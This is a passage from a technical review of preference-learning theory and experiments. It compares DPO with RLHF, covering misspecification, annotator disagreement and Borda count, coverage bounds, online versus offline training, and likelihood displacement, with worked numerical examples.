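The example only works if the dataset is unbalanced. Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe samples both answers of each pair from the reference policy. In this case, that would make the three pairs equally common, and DPO would move in the right direction. But developers often reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models, so they have little control over how common each pair is.

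Gopalan and colleagues also derived a remedy, AuxDPO. It gives every answer in the dataset an extra adjustable score, which absorbs the part of the reward that the policy can't express. A constraint allows only scores that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged, at least for policies close to the reference. In the three-answer example, AuxDPO can fit the data exactly by adding the same amount to the scores of A and B and setting θ = −1/(2β). RLHF arrives at the same θ when β is large.

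AuxDPO had higher preference accuracy than DPO in all twelve combinations of language model, benchmark and training data where the team measured it. The models ranged from Qwen3 0.6B to Llama 3.1 8B. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.3% on MMLU-Pro with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO. DPO lowered the model's score in five of the ten subjects the team listed, including law and history, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten.

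The theory came before these experiments and correctly predicted the direction of their results. It also implies that AuxDPO's advantage should be larger when the policy is less flexible. In experiments that varied the share of trainable parameters, the paper reports a significant advantage when only the last block of the network, or a small adapter within it, was trainable.

The experiments are less closely linked to the three-answer example than these results suggest. Misspecification forces errors on the training pairs only if the policy has too few parameters to fit them all. Gopalan and colleagues note that a dataset usually contains far fewer pairs than the model has parameters. A network with billions of parameters can fit tens of thousands of comparisons, and its errors are then more likely to involve answers outside the dataset. AuxDPO's extra scores might also help for another reason,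 such as absorbing mistaken labels. A more direct test would change only the proportions of the pairs and check for the predicted reversal.

### Cases that favor RLHF or DPO

Shi and colleagues, whose theory predicts which method wins when the policy or the reward model is too weak, used a similar set of three answers to prove that the gaps can be real. A and B both have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The restricted policy is the same as before, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can make C unlikely only by favoring A over B or B over A.

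RLHF makes this trade when β is small. With θ = 3, for example, the probability of C falls to 5% and the expected reward rises from 0.67 to 0.95, while the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.09. DPO stays at θ = 0 because the comparisons of A with C push θ up, those of B with C push it down by the same amount, and the 50–50 split between A and B keeps it at 0. DPO is trained to match every comparison, including the tie between two good answers, while RLHF's objective allows the policy to favor one of them if that increases the reward enough to outweigh the penalty.

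The opposite case uses the same answers but restricts the reward model instead of the policy. The reward model's score for C must be the average of its scores for A and B. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimize and leaves the policy unchanged. DPO finds the true optimal policy, which at β = 0.1 produces C about twice in 100,000 samples.

If RLHF and DPO have the same restriction, they produce the same policy. Sampling new pairs during training can then help DPO, because it changes the weights on the errors. But Shi and colleagues found a case where only the policy is too weak and the gap between the two methods remains, even with a sampler designed to make DPO's updates resemble those of RLHF.

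Gopalan and colleagues criticize the first of these examples because it relies on a symmetric reward and shows only that DPO may fail to improve the model. Their own example shows that DPO can make the model worse. Either example is enough to refute the claim that the two methods are always equivalent.

Shi and colleagues ran tests on GPT-2 Large that weakened either the policy or the reward model. They also ran one that weakened both, and RLHF did worse in it. The theory allows either outcome in that case, so the result could not have contradicted it. A more informative test varied the scale of the rewards, because a calculation had shown that online DPO approximates the RLHF objective when differences in reward are small and may diverge from it when they are large. The team multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF gained a clear advantage as the scale increased. All of these experiments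 used three random seeds.

One of the earlier studies that Shi and colleagues cite as support fits the theory badly. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At any given distance from the reference policy, DPO earned more reward than PPO. Shi and colleagues attribute this to PPO's weak reward model. But DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores, and under the theory, RLHF with a perfect reward can't do worse than DPO. The likeliest explanation is that PPO failed to find the best policy, and that this affected the result more than anything the theory describes. The theory excludes this possibility by assuming exact optimization.

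### Annotators who disagree

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% preference comes from a single scale of quality plus randomness. The same figure could equally arise if 80% of people always preferred one answer and 20% always preferred the other. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator was. It proves that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others.

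The proof is brief if the data compare all pairs equally often. At the minimum of the reward model's loss, the predicted wins of each answer must add up to its actual wins:

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the fraction of people who prefer answer i to answer j. The left side is larger for answers with higher rewards. The order of the rewards must therefore be the order of the total wins on the right, whether or not any Bradley-Terry model fits the data. An unrestricted DPO policy fits the same reward, so its implicit reward has the same order.

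Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the learned reward favors A by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But B's mean utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy for the learned reward gives A with odds of 58 to 1. More labels would make the estimate of A's 60% win rate more precise, but the policy would still favor A.

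The example depends on people choosing without error. If each person instead follows their own Bradley-Terry model, the 60% who slightly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while the other 40% almost always pick B. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, and the learned reward favors B, as the mean utility does. People with weaker preferences choose less consistently, so their choices reveal something about how strongly they feel. Choices reveal less about this as the differences in utility grow. If all the utilities are three times as large, A wins 57% of the comparisons and the learned reward favors A again, even though B still has the higher mean utility.

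The learned ranking of two answers can also depend on a third. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer A to C and 95% prefer B to C. B wins an average of 67.5% of its comparisons and A wins 65%, so the learned reward puts B first although most people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first. IPO behaves the same way because its optimal policy depends on each answer's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's closed-form solution to separate this effect of sampling from the effect of the reference policy.

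The Borda result also casts doubt on one of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' toy experiments, in which one of four answers beat each of the others 75% of the time. They report that DPO instead preferred an answer that beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to each of the other two 75% of the time, and they attribute this to the log-odds exaggerating the 99%. But that answer wins only about half of its comparisons on average, so if all pairs count equally, it can't have the highest reward at the exact minimum of the loss. The outcome must then have come from the sampling or the training.

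Siththaranjan and colleagues tested language models using a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, so the hidden context was which criterion applied. They trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then used them to score answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help. The reward model trained on the whole dataset scored the harmful answer higher in about a quarter of cases, far more often than the one trained on harmlessness alone. The team's alternative method, which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer and judges answers by the low end, roughly halved that rate with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

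This experiment confirms that pooling conflicting labels can produce a harmful compromise, and that a model can detect the conflict. It doesn't test the Borda formula, which assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers to a prompt. Real datasets typically contain one pair per prompt, so the reward model has to generalize across prompts to rank any other answers. The experiment also didn't train policies on the reward models.

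Later work bounded how much average utility the method can lose. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user's choices follow an individual Bradley-Terry model. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the trained policy. Even with no KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF and DPO grows at least in proportion to how reliably users pick the answer they like better, which matches the effect of hesitation in the 60–40 example. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially or have no limit, depending on how developers sample the pairs. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, has about the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much utility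 the methods lose on a typical dataset.

### Ranking accuracy in trained models

The exact solution implies that, after preference training, a model should usually give the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can check this by measuring its ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the preferred answer has the higher probability.

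Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy for the leading openly available models of the time and found that most scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They also used the ratio formula above to calculate the accuracy that perfect optimization would achieve, and the real models fell well short of it. With an 80% preference and β = 0.1, the exact solution ranks a pair correctly unless the reference model favored the rejected answer by more than a million to one.

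DPO's loss compares the policy with the reference, so it can fall substantially on a pair without reversing the model's original ranking. Suppose the reference model favors the rejected answer by 20 nats, which can easily happen if the preferred answer is longer. With β = 0.1, the loss for that pair starts at 0.69 and has to fall below 0.13 before the ranking changes. But the implicit reward has the right order as soon as training raises the preferred answer's probability at all relative to the rejected one's. Accuracy on the training objective can therefore be high while ranking accuracy stays low. The DPO models in Shi and colleagues' data-scarcity experiment, for example, all reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs.

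Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy tracks the win rate, the usual measure of success, only while the model is still close to the reference model, so low accuracy doesn't mean that preference training failed. The measured accuracies do show that the exact solution doesn't describe trained models accurately. Training moves models in the direction the formula predicts, but not nearly as far.

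Gopalan and colleagues more recently made the same kind of measurement, but they report preference accuracy as a change relative to the untrained model. When the training and test pairs came from the same benchmark, DPO raised ranking accuracy by 40% to 77% of its starting value, so it can reorder many answers. When the models were trained on UltraFeedback instead, DPO's effect on the same benchmarks ranged from a 14% gain to an 8% loss. The loss was for Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest of the three models, on a benchmark for reward models. In that test, AuxDPO raised accuracy by 18%, while IPO lowered it as much as DPO did.

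## Bounds on how much the data must cover, and online against offline training

The equivalence of DPO and RLHF requires the reference policy to give every answer a nonzero probability. A language model meets this condition because its output layer gives every token a nonzero probability. But an answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear in a dataset sampled from the model, so training provides no direct information about it. Coverage bounds account for this rarity.

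### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient of a policy is the largest ratio between the probability it gives an answer and the probability of that answer in the data. If the data come from the reference policy, this is

C(π) = max π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

with the maximum taken over all prompts and answers.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. A policy that gives A 10% of the time and B 90% has a coefficient of 0.9/0.499, or about 1.8. A policy that always gives C has a coefficient of 1,000.

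The coefficient limits how much the average error can grow when the policy moves away from the data. If a reward model is exactly right about A and B but has a squared error of 1 on C, which the reference policy gives once in 1,000 answers, its average squared error on that policy's answers is 0.001. On the answers of the policy that always gives C, the average is 1, which is 1,000 times as large.

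*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses two versions of the condition. Global coverage requires one constant to bound the coefficient of every possible policy. In the example this constant is 1,000, one divided by the probability of the rarest answer. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. A policy within 0.5 nats of the reference can give C at most 12.7% of the time, so the constant falls to about 127. Single-policy coverage is weaker still and applies only to the policy the learner is trying to match.

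For a language model the global constant is astronomically large. With about 10^470 possible 100-token answers, the constant is at least 10^470.

### How an offline learner can fail

Song and colleagues proved upper bounds on how far DPO and RLHF can fall short of the best value of the RLHF objective. The DPO bound is proportional to the global constant times √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's answers. The RLHF bound has the same form but uses the local constant, and ε is the error of the reward model. It also assumes exact optimization and a reward model whose scores have absolute value at most R.

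They also constructed a case in which DPO fails without global coverage. There are three answers, and the reference policy never gives the third, so the loss does not constrain its probability, as in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' example. If a policy multiplies the optimal policy's probabilities for the first two answers by exp(−e/β) and gives the remaining probability to the third, its implicit rewards for the first two are wrong by only e. With e = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the factor is 0.905, so the third answer gets a probability of 9.5%. The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, so the RLHF objective is minus infinity. Earlier constructions of this kind needed arbitrarily large reward errors or unanimous preferences, but this one does not.

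RLHF avoids the failure because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so any chance of giving the third answer would incur an infinite penalty. This protection depends on the reward limit R, and Song and colleagues concede that the same example could defeat RLHF if the reward model could give the third answer an unlimited score. They consider the limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

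The infinite loss also depends on a reference probability of exactly zero. If the third answer instead had a reference probability of one in a billion, giving it 9.5% of the time would add only about 0.17 to the penalty at β = 0.1. The policy would still give an unevaluated answer about one time in ten.

The analysis led the team to develop hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the original pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and its divergence from the reference fell from 69 to 49 nats. The smaller divergence is expected because HyPO penalizes it directly, but the higher win rate supports the theory. For Llama 3 8B Instruct the gain was smaller, from 28.4% to 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a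 benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The team notes that HyPO's win rates on the summaries were below published results for PPO.

An offline method can avoid the need for global coverage by not trusting its estimated reward everywhere. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the dataset. They then use the lowest adjusted probability that any of the policies gives an answer, which favors answers on which the policies agree. In the tabular case, their guarantee requires only single-policy coverage. Earlier methods achieved this by assuming knowledge of the distribution that produced the data, which developers lack if the answers came from a proprietary model. Barla and colleagues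 report improvements over DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

### Coverage that improves during training

The bounds above treat coverage as fixed, but an online learner collects new data as its policy changes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied this process for online DPO with a new batch of pairs in each round.

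The analysis assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a linear softmax policy, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y)). The features φ are fixed and training changes only θ. It also assumes that some θ* gives the optimal policy exactly, that the labels follow the true preference probabilities, and that answers from the optimal policy vary in every direction of the feature space. The coverage coefficient compares how much the features vary under two policies. It is never larger than the maximum ratio of the two policies' probabilities and can be much smaller.

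If the current parameters are within a distance r of θ*, the distance after the next update satisfies roughly

r_next² ≤ K · C(r) / n,

where n is the number of pairs in the batch, K collects the constants, and C(r) is the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy within distance r. Since C(r) is smaller near the target, an update that brings the policy closer also makes the next batch more informative.

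If C(r) = e^(2r), which is always a valid upper bound, and K/n = 1/200, the bound on the distance falls from 3 to 1.42, 0.29, 0.095, 0.078 and 0.076 over five rounds. If all five batches came from the initial policy, the bound would be 0.64, and an offline learner would need about 346 batches to reach 0.076. But with batches a fifth as large, the bound after the first online round would be 3.2, so it would not guarantee any progress.

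The theorem has the same threshold. The number of pairs in each batch must be at least proportional to the initial coverage coefficient C. Above that, the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. To reach a distance of ε, an offline learner needs at least about C/ε² pairs in the worst case. The online learner needs about R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε), whichever is larger, where R here bounds the size of θ. It still needs many labels for a precise estimate, but C no longer multiplies the 1/ε² term.

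Besides online sampling, Kim and colleagues get this improvement with a fixed distribution of prompts and answers, which they designed to spread the data evenly over the feature space. If half of each batch comes from this distribution, two rounds are enough and the dependence on C disappears.

### What a worst-case bound can support

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even when its implicit reward is very accurate on the data. Their upper bounds are weaker evidence about which method is better. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so the method with the larger bound may still have the smaller error.

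At common settings, these bounds are too loose to be numerically useful. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the RLHF bound covers all policies within 2R/β = 20 nats of the reference. These include a policy that always gives an answer whose reference probability is two in a billion, so the local constant is at least 485 million. Kim and colleagues' constants are similarly large. With 1,000 features and β = 0.1, their formula requires more than 5 billion pairs to guarantee a Euclidean distance below 1, whereas in practice models improve after training on tens of thousands of pairs.

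Kim and colleagues' lower bound proves that no offline method can do better in the worst case, where the initial policy is chosen to sample the informative answers as rarely as possible. A supervised fine-tuned model may sample them far more often.

The bounds show that the quantity that matters is how often the trained policy gives answers that the data rarely contain. HyPO, for example, is designed around this quantity. Only experiments can show how much this quantity matters for a given model.

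### Online, semi-online and offline training compared

Kim and colleagues tested their account on the Reddit task with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used the same larger reward model to label the pairs for online and offline DPO. Online DPO improved over five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first pass through the data. But the offline run made five passes over the pairs from the first round, so the online run also had five times as many labelled pairs. A fairer comparison would have given the offline run five separate batches from the initial model. The team tracked win rates and reward scores, so the experiment supports the predicted outcome but does not show that better coverage caused it.

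On general chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length. Three rounds of online DPO raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%. The shrinking online gains fit the theory, but most training curves flatten this way. Earlier studies had already found that online training does better, so the theory explains a known result.

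The paper made a more distinctive prediction about REBEL, an online method that measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference. If each round finds the exact optimum, K rounds have the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight β by K, and the policy eventually gives only the highest-scoring answer. As predicted, REBEL's win rate declined, but by less than one point, from a peak of 43.8% in the third round to 42.9% by the fifth, while a corrected version kept improving to 44.1%.

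Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that generates the answers receives the latest weights. In offline training it keeps its initial weights throughout, in fully online training it gets new ones after every step, and semi-online training lies between these. All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained some models on mathematics, where a program checked the final answers, and others on users' requests to a chatbot, where a reward model scored the answers. They also included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

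| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9% | unstable |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO did clearly worse than every other method on both tasks. The semi-online runs did about as well as the fully online ones. In mathematics, even a delay of 100 steps did no measurable harm, but the same delay made training on the chatbot requests too unstable to use. These results fit the coverage account, since Kim and colleagues' learner also works in batches and needs only a few of them. But the AlpacaEval gap of about 30 points partly reflects style. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, and the online and semi-online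 models' answers grew longer during training. However, the win rates are adjusted for length, and the team also corrected for length when choosing which checkpoints to test.

### An explicit preference model as the cause

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, propose a different explanation for some of the advantage usually credited to on-policy data. Iterative methods usually train a separate preference model to label new answers, while offline DPO relies on the implicit reward of its own policy. If the separate model learns more from the same pairs, that could explain part of the advantage.

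The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a dataset of single-turn conversations. A larger "gold" reward model labelled the original pairs and judged the results. The explicit preference model had the same architecture, starting point and training pairs as the policy. In a comparison of the two kinds of model, the explicit one matched the gold model's preference probabilities more closely and was better at picking the best and worst of several generated answers.

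The team then developed DP3O, an offline method that trains the policy on the explicit model's predicted probabilities as well as the original labels. They also ran iterative DPO, using each kind of model to label the new answers. The table gives average win rates against the starting model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers.

| | Implicit reward | Explicit preference model |
|---|---|---|
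| Original pairs only | 63.3% (DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| Three rounds of new answers | 66.8% | 72.7% |

The explicit model added 4.7 points offline and 5.9 points in the iterative runs. New answers added 3.5 points with the implicit reward and 4.7 with the explicit model. The explicit model and new answers thus appear to contribute roughly equally. DP3O also benefits from using probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, and an iterative version of it reached 74.3%. The iterative runs chose the best and worst of eight answers, which probably gives clearer contrasts than the original pairs, so the gain from new answers isn't due to on-policy sampling alone.

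Zhang and colleagues suggest that explicit models learn better because they are less flexible. In their theory, the upper bound on a preference model's error grows with the logarithm of the number of functions the model can represent. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model of each kind on random labels. The implicit model memorized them almost perfectly in three passes, while the explicit model did no better than guessing. This shows that DPO overfits more easily in those settings. But a larger bound doesn't prove a larger error, and longer training might let the explicit model memorize the labels too.

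Experiments that change only one factor give the strongest evidence for separating the two explanations. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the same program labelled the answers in every regime, with no learned preference model. Online training still did better by about five points, so an explicit preference model can't be the whole explanation. On-policy data can't be either, because in Zhang and colleagues' iterative runs the policy generated new answers in both versions, and changing only the labelling model changed the result by almost six points. Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiment changed both factors at once, so it can't separate their effects.

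Neither result shows that on-policy data helps because of coverage. Showing this would require measuring coverage during training, or testing for the predicted threshold by checking whether extra rounds stop helping when the batches are too small.

Iteration also depends on good labels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the original labels at random, offline DPO's win rate fell to 37.6%. Iterative DPO did far worse, with a win rate of 19.3% after its first round and 11.3% after its third. Kim and colleagues' theory assumes correct labels, and they note that if the source of labels is faulty, the policy converges to that source's preferences. Better coverage then only speeds up convergence to the wrong preferences.

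### Direct Nash Optimization in practice

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset et al., 2024) has unusually strong theoretical guarantees and doesn't assume Bradley-Terry preferences. If each update is exact, every new policy beats the previous one at least half the time, and the average of all the policies converges to a policy that no other beats more than half the time, which is the goal of Nash learning. When updates are learned from data, the guarantee also requires realizability and bounded rewards, and it is informative only if a coverage coefficient is small.

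In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the practical version of DNO and concluded that these guarantees don't apply to it. The practical version resembles iterative DPO, with an AI judge rating several answers from the current policy and one from a stronger teacher model. Unless the rewards are rescaled, the theory's loss function would give the better answer in a pair a target probability of winning of at most 73%. The practical version treats the better answer as certain to win, and keeps only pairs with a large difference in ratings to make this more reasonable. It also keeps only the final model, although the convergence result applies to the average of all rounds.

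Three rounds raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for offline DPO. For Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, compared with 7.1% for offline DPO. The gains are large, but each result comes from a single run. GPT-4o supplied the teacher's answers, rated the candidates, acted as the opponent and judged the final comparison, so some of the gain may come from the models imitating its style.

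Changes to individual parts of the method suggest where the gains came from. Results differed by at most 2.1 points, with no trend, when one, three, five or seven answers per prompt were sampled from the current policy. Removing the teacher's answers lowered the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, about the same as offline DPO, although the two runs differed in their data and amount of training. A run without the pairs carried over from earlier rounds scored 9.9 points lower than a matched run.

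These results don't fit the rule that data from the current policy are always best, since the teacher's answers and the older pairs both come from elsewhere. Coverage could explain why the teacher's answers help, because they include good responses that the student would rarely produce. They could also help simply by teaching the student to write like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues didn't run offline DPO on the first round's pairs for the same number of updates, so their results don't show whether repeated sampling adds anything.

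## Gradient calculations and the falling probability of preferred answers

During DPO, the probability of preferred answers often falls along with that of rejected ones, even though preference training is meant to make preferred answers more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

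Several teams had observed the fall in the probability of preferred answers before anyone had a good theory of it. The theories therefore explain a known result, but some also led to new predictions that researchers could test.

### Why the loss permits a fall

The DPO loss constrains only the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, so a third answer can gain at the expense of both, as in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' three-answer example. Suppose a model gives preferred answer A and rejected answer B 40% each, and a third answer C 20%. If training changes these to 10%, 1% and 89%, the loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.693 to 0.585. It would fall by the same amount if they became 80%, 8% and 12%. For this reason, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that moving the ratios in the right direction doesn't establish that a model's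 answers have improved.

The result of a training run depends on how the model's parameters connect the answers. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each option. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If every answer had its own logit, as in the tabular case, a gradient step on this pair would raise A's logit, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, so A's probability would always rise. A single pair can therefore cause likelihood displacement only if the answers share parameters.

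### The effect of one small step

Let g₊ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let g₋ be the same for the rejected answer. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g₊ − g₋. To first order, the log-probabilities change by

- s · (‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋) for the preferred answer, and
- s · (g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²) for the rejected answer,

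where s is positive and depends on the learning rate and the loss. The preferred answer becomes less likely whenever g₊·g₋ is larger than ‖g₊‖². If the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and their inner product is 1.6, for example, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 0.6s and the rejected answer's by 2.4s. The gap between them still widens, so the loss goes down. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement and derives similar conditions for a whole family of losses.

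The calculation holds for any network if the step is small enough, but it doesn't explain what makes the two gradients overlap. Razin and colleagues simplified the network to find out.

### Pairs with similar embeddings

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. It then multiplies h by an output matrix W, which has one row per token, to get the logits. Razin and colleagues treat every hidden embedding as a free parameter, ignoring the network that produces it. They also assume gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

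Take a prompt with one-token answers, and let D be the preferred token's row of W minus the rejected token's row. Training moves h in the direction D. The preferred token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

⟨W₊, D⟩ − Σ π(z)⟨W_z, D⟩ + ‖h‖² · (1 − π₊ + π₋),

where the sum covers all tokens z, and π₊ and π₋ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens. The last term comes from training the output matrix. It is always positive and has the same form as the change in the tabular case. The other terms compare what the preferred token gains from the movement of h with the average gain of all tokens, and this difference can be negative.

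For example, suppose that one feature runs from negative to affirmative, and that "Yes", "No" and "Never" have values of 2, −2 and −3 on it. The model starts with probabilities of 5%, 80% and 15% for the three answers. If it learns to prefer "No" to "Never", D is −2 − (−3) = 1, so the embedding moves in the affirmative direction. After it moves one unit, with the output matrix held fixed, the probabilities are 76%, 22% and 2%. The loss is lower because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but most of the probability has moved to "Yes".

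Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most probability. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 65% to 44%, and "yes" gained again. A large fall isn't always harmful. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but it shifted to variants such as lowercase "yes".

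For longer answers, the effect of training also depends on the hidden embeddings at each position. Let H₊ be the sum of these embeddings over the preferred answer and H₋ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖².

This has the same form as the general condition, with sums of embeddings in place of gradients. In the exact theorem, each pair of positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in real models, and they set them all to one.

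To test the score as a predictor, they ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by CHES score before training, for each of three models, and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The log-probability of preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits separating the two answers nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted the fall. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change and the order of the groups, but it doesn't predict the size of the change. Length may account for some of the success, since pairs with high scores often had longer rejected answers, and neither edit count nor embedding similarity measures length.

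### A model that learns to refuse less

Razin and colleagues also trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and the training data ranked refusals above answers that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model ranked them. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on requests held out from training.

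For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, similar to the choice between "No" and "Never". Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates above their starting values. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less.

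The experiment supports the similarity explanation, although the experiment may not have needed such a refined score. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low scores, so a developer could have found many of the useful pairs by reading the labels. In general chat, DPO usually improves models despite likelihood displacement, so Razin and colleagues suggest that the displacement there is often benign.

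More recent work questions whether developers should discard similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) instead trains on difficult pairs in a different way, and reports that this gives better results for Llama-3-8B than two modified losses that others designed to prevent displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps such pairs, but treats them as noisy comparisons instead of training on them directly.

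### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, started from a different simplification. Their model chooses among tokens using fixed features and trains only the output layer. They analyzed the part of the DPO update that pushes the rejected token down. If token i has probability pᵢ, a step of strength s changes the logits by

- +s · pᵢ for every other token i, and
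- −s · (1 − p) for the rejected token, where p is its own probability.

The most likely tokens therefore gain the most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 8%, 1.9% and 0.1%, and a step with s = 1 pushes down the rarest. The most likely token rises to 95.4%, while the 8% token falls to 3.7%, although the step didn't target it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If the step had pushed down the most likely token instead, the 8% token would have risen to 9.4%. The effect is strongest when the model already gives the rejected answer a low probability, as it often does if another model wrote it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that also process images.

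The calculation leaves out the upward push on the preferred answer. If both answers are single tokens following the same text, the two pushes have equal strength, and the terms containing pᵢ cancel. The step then raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected one's, as in the tabular case, so the preferred token becomes more likely. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the texts before the two tokens are dissimilar. In longer answers, those texts differ once the answers diverge.

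They tested the account on several Pythia and Qwen models. During DPO, the probability of nearly every answer they tracked fell, including rephrasings of both answers in a pair. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. In an experiment on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also found probability concentrating on the outputs the model was most confident in.

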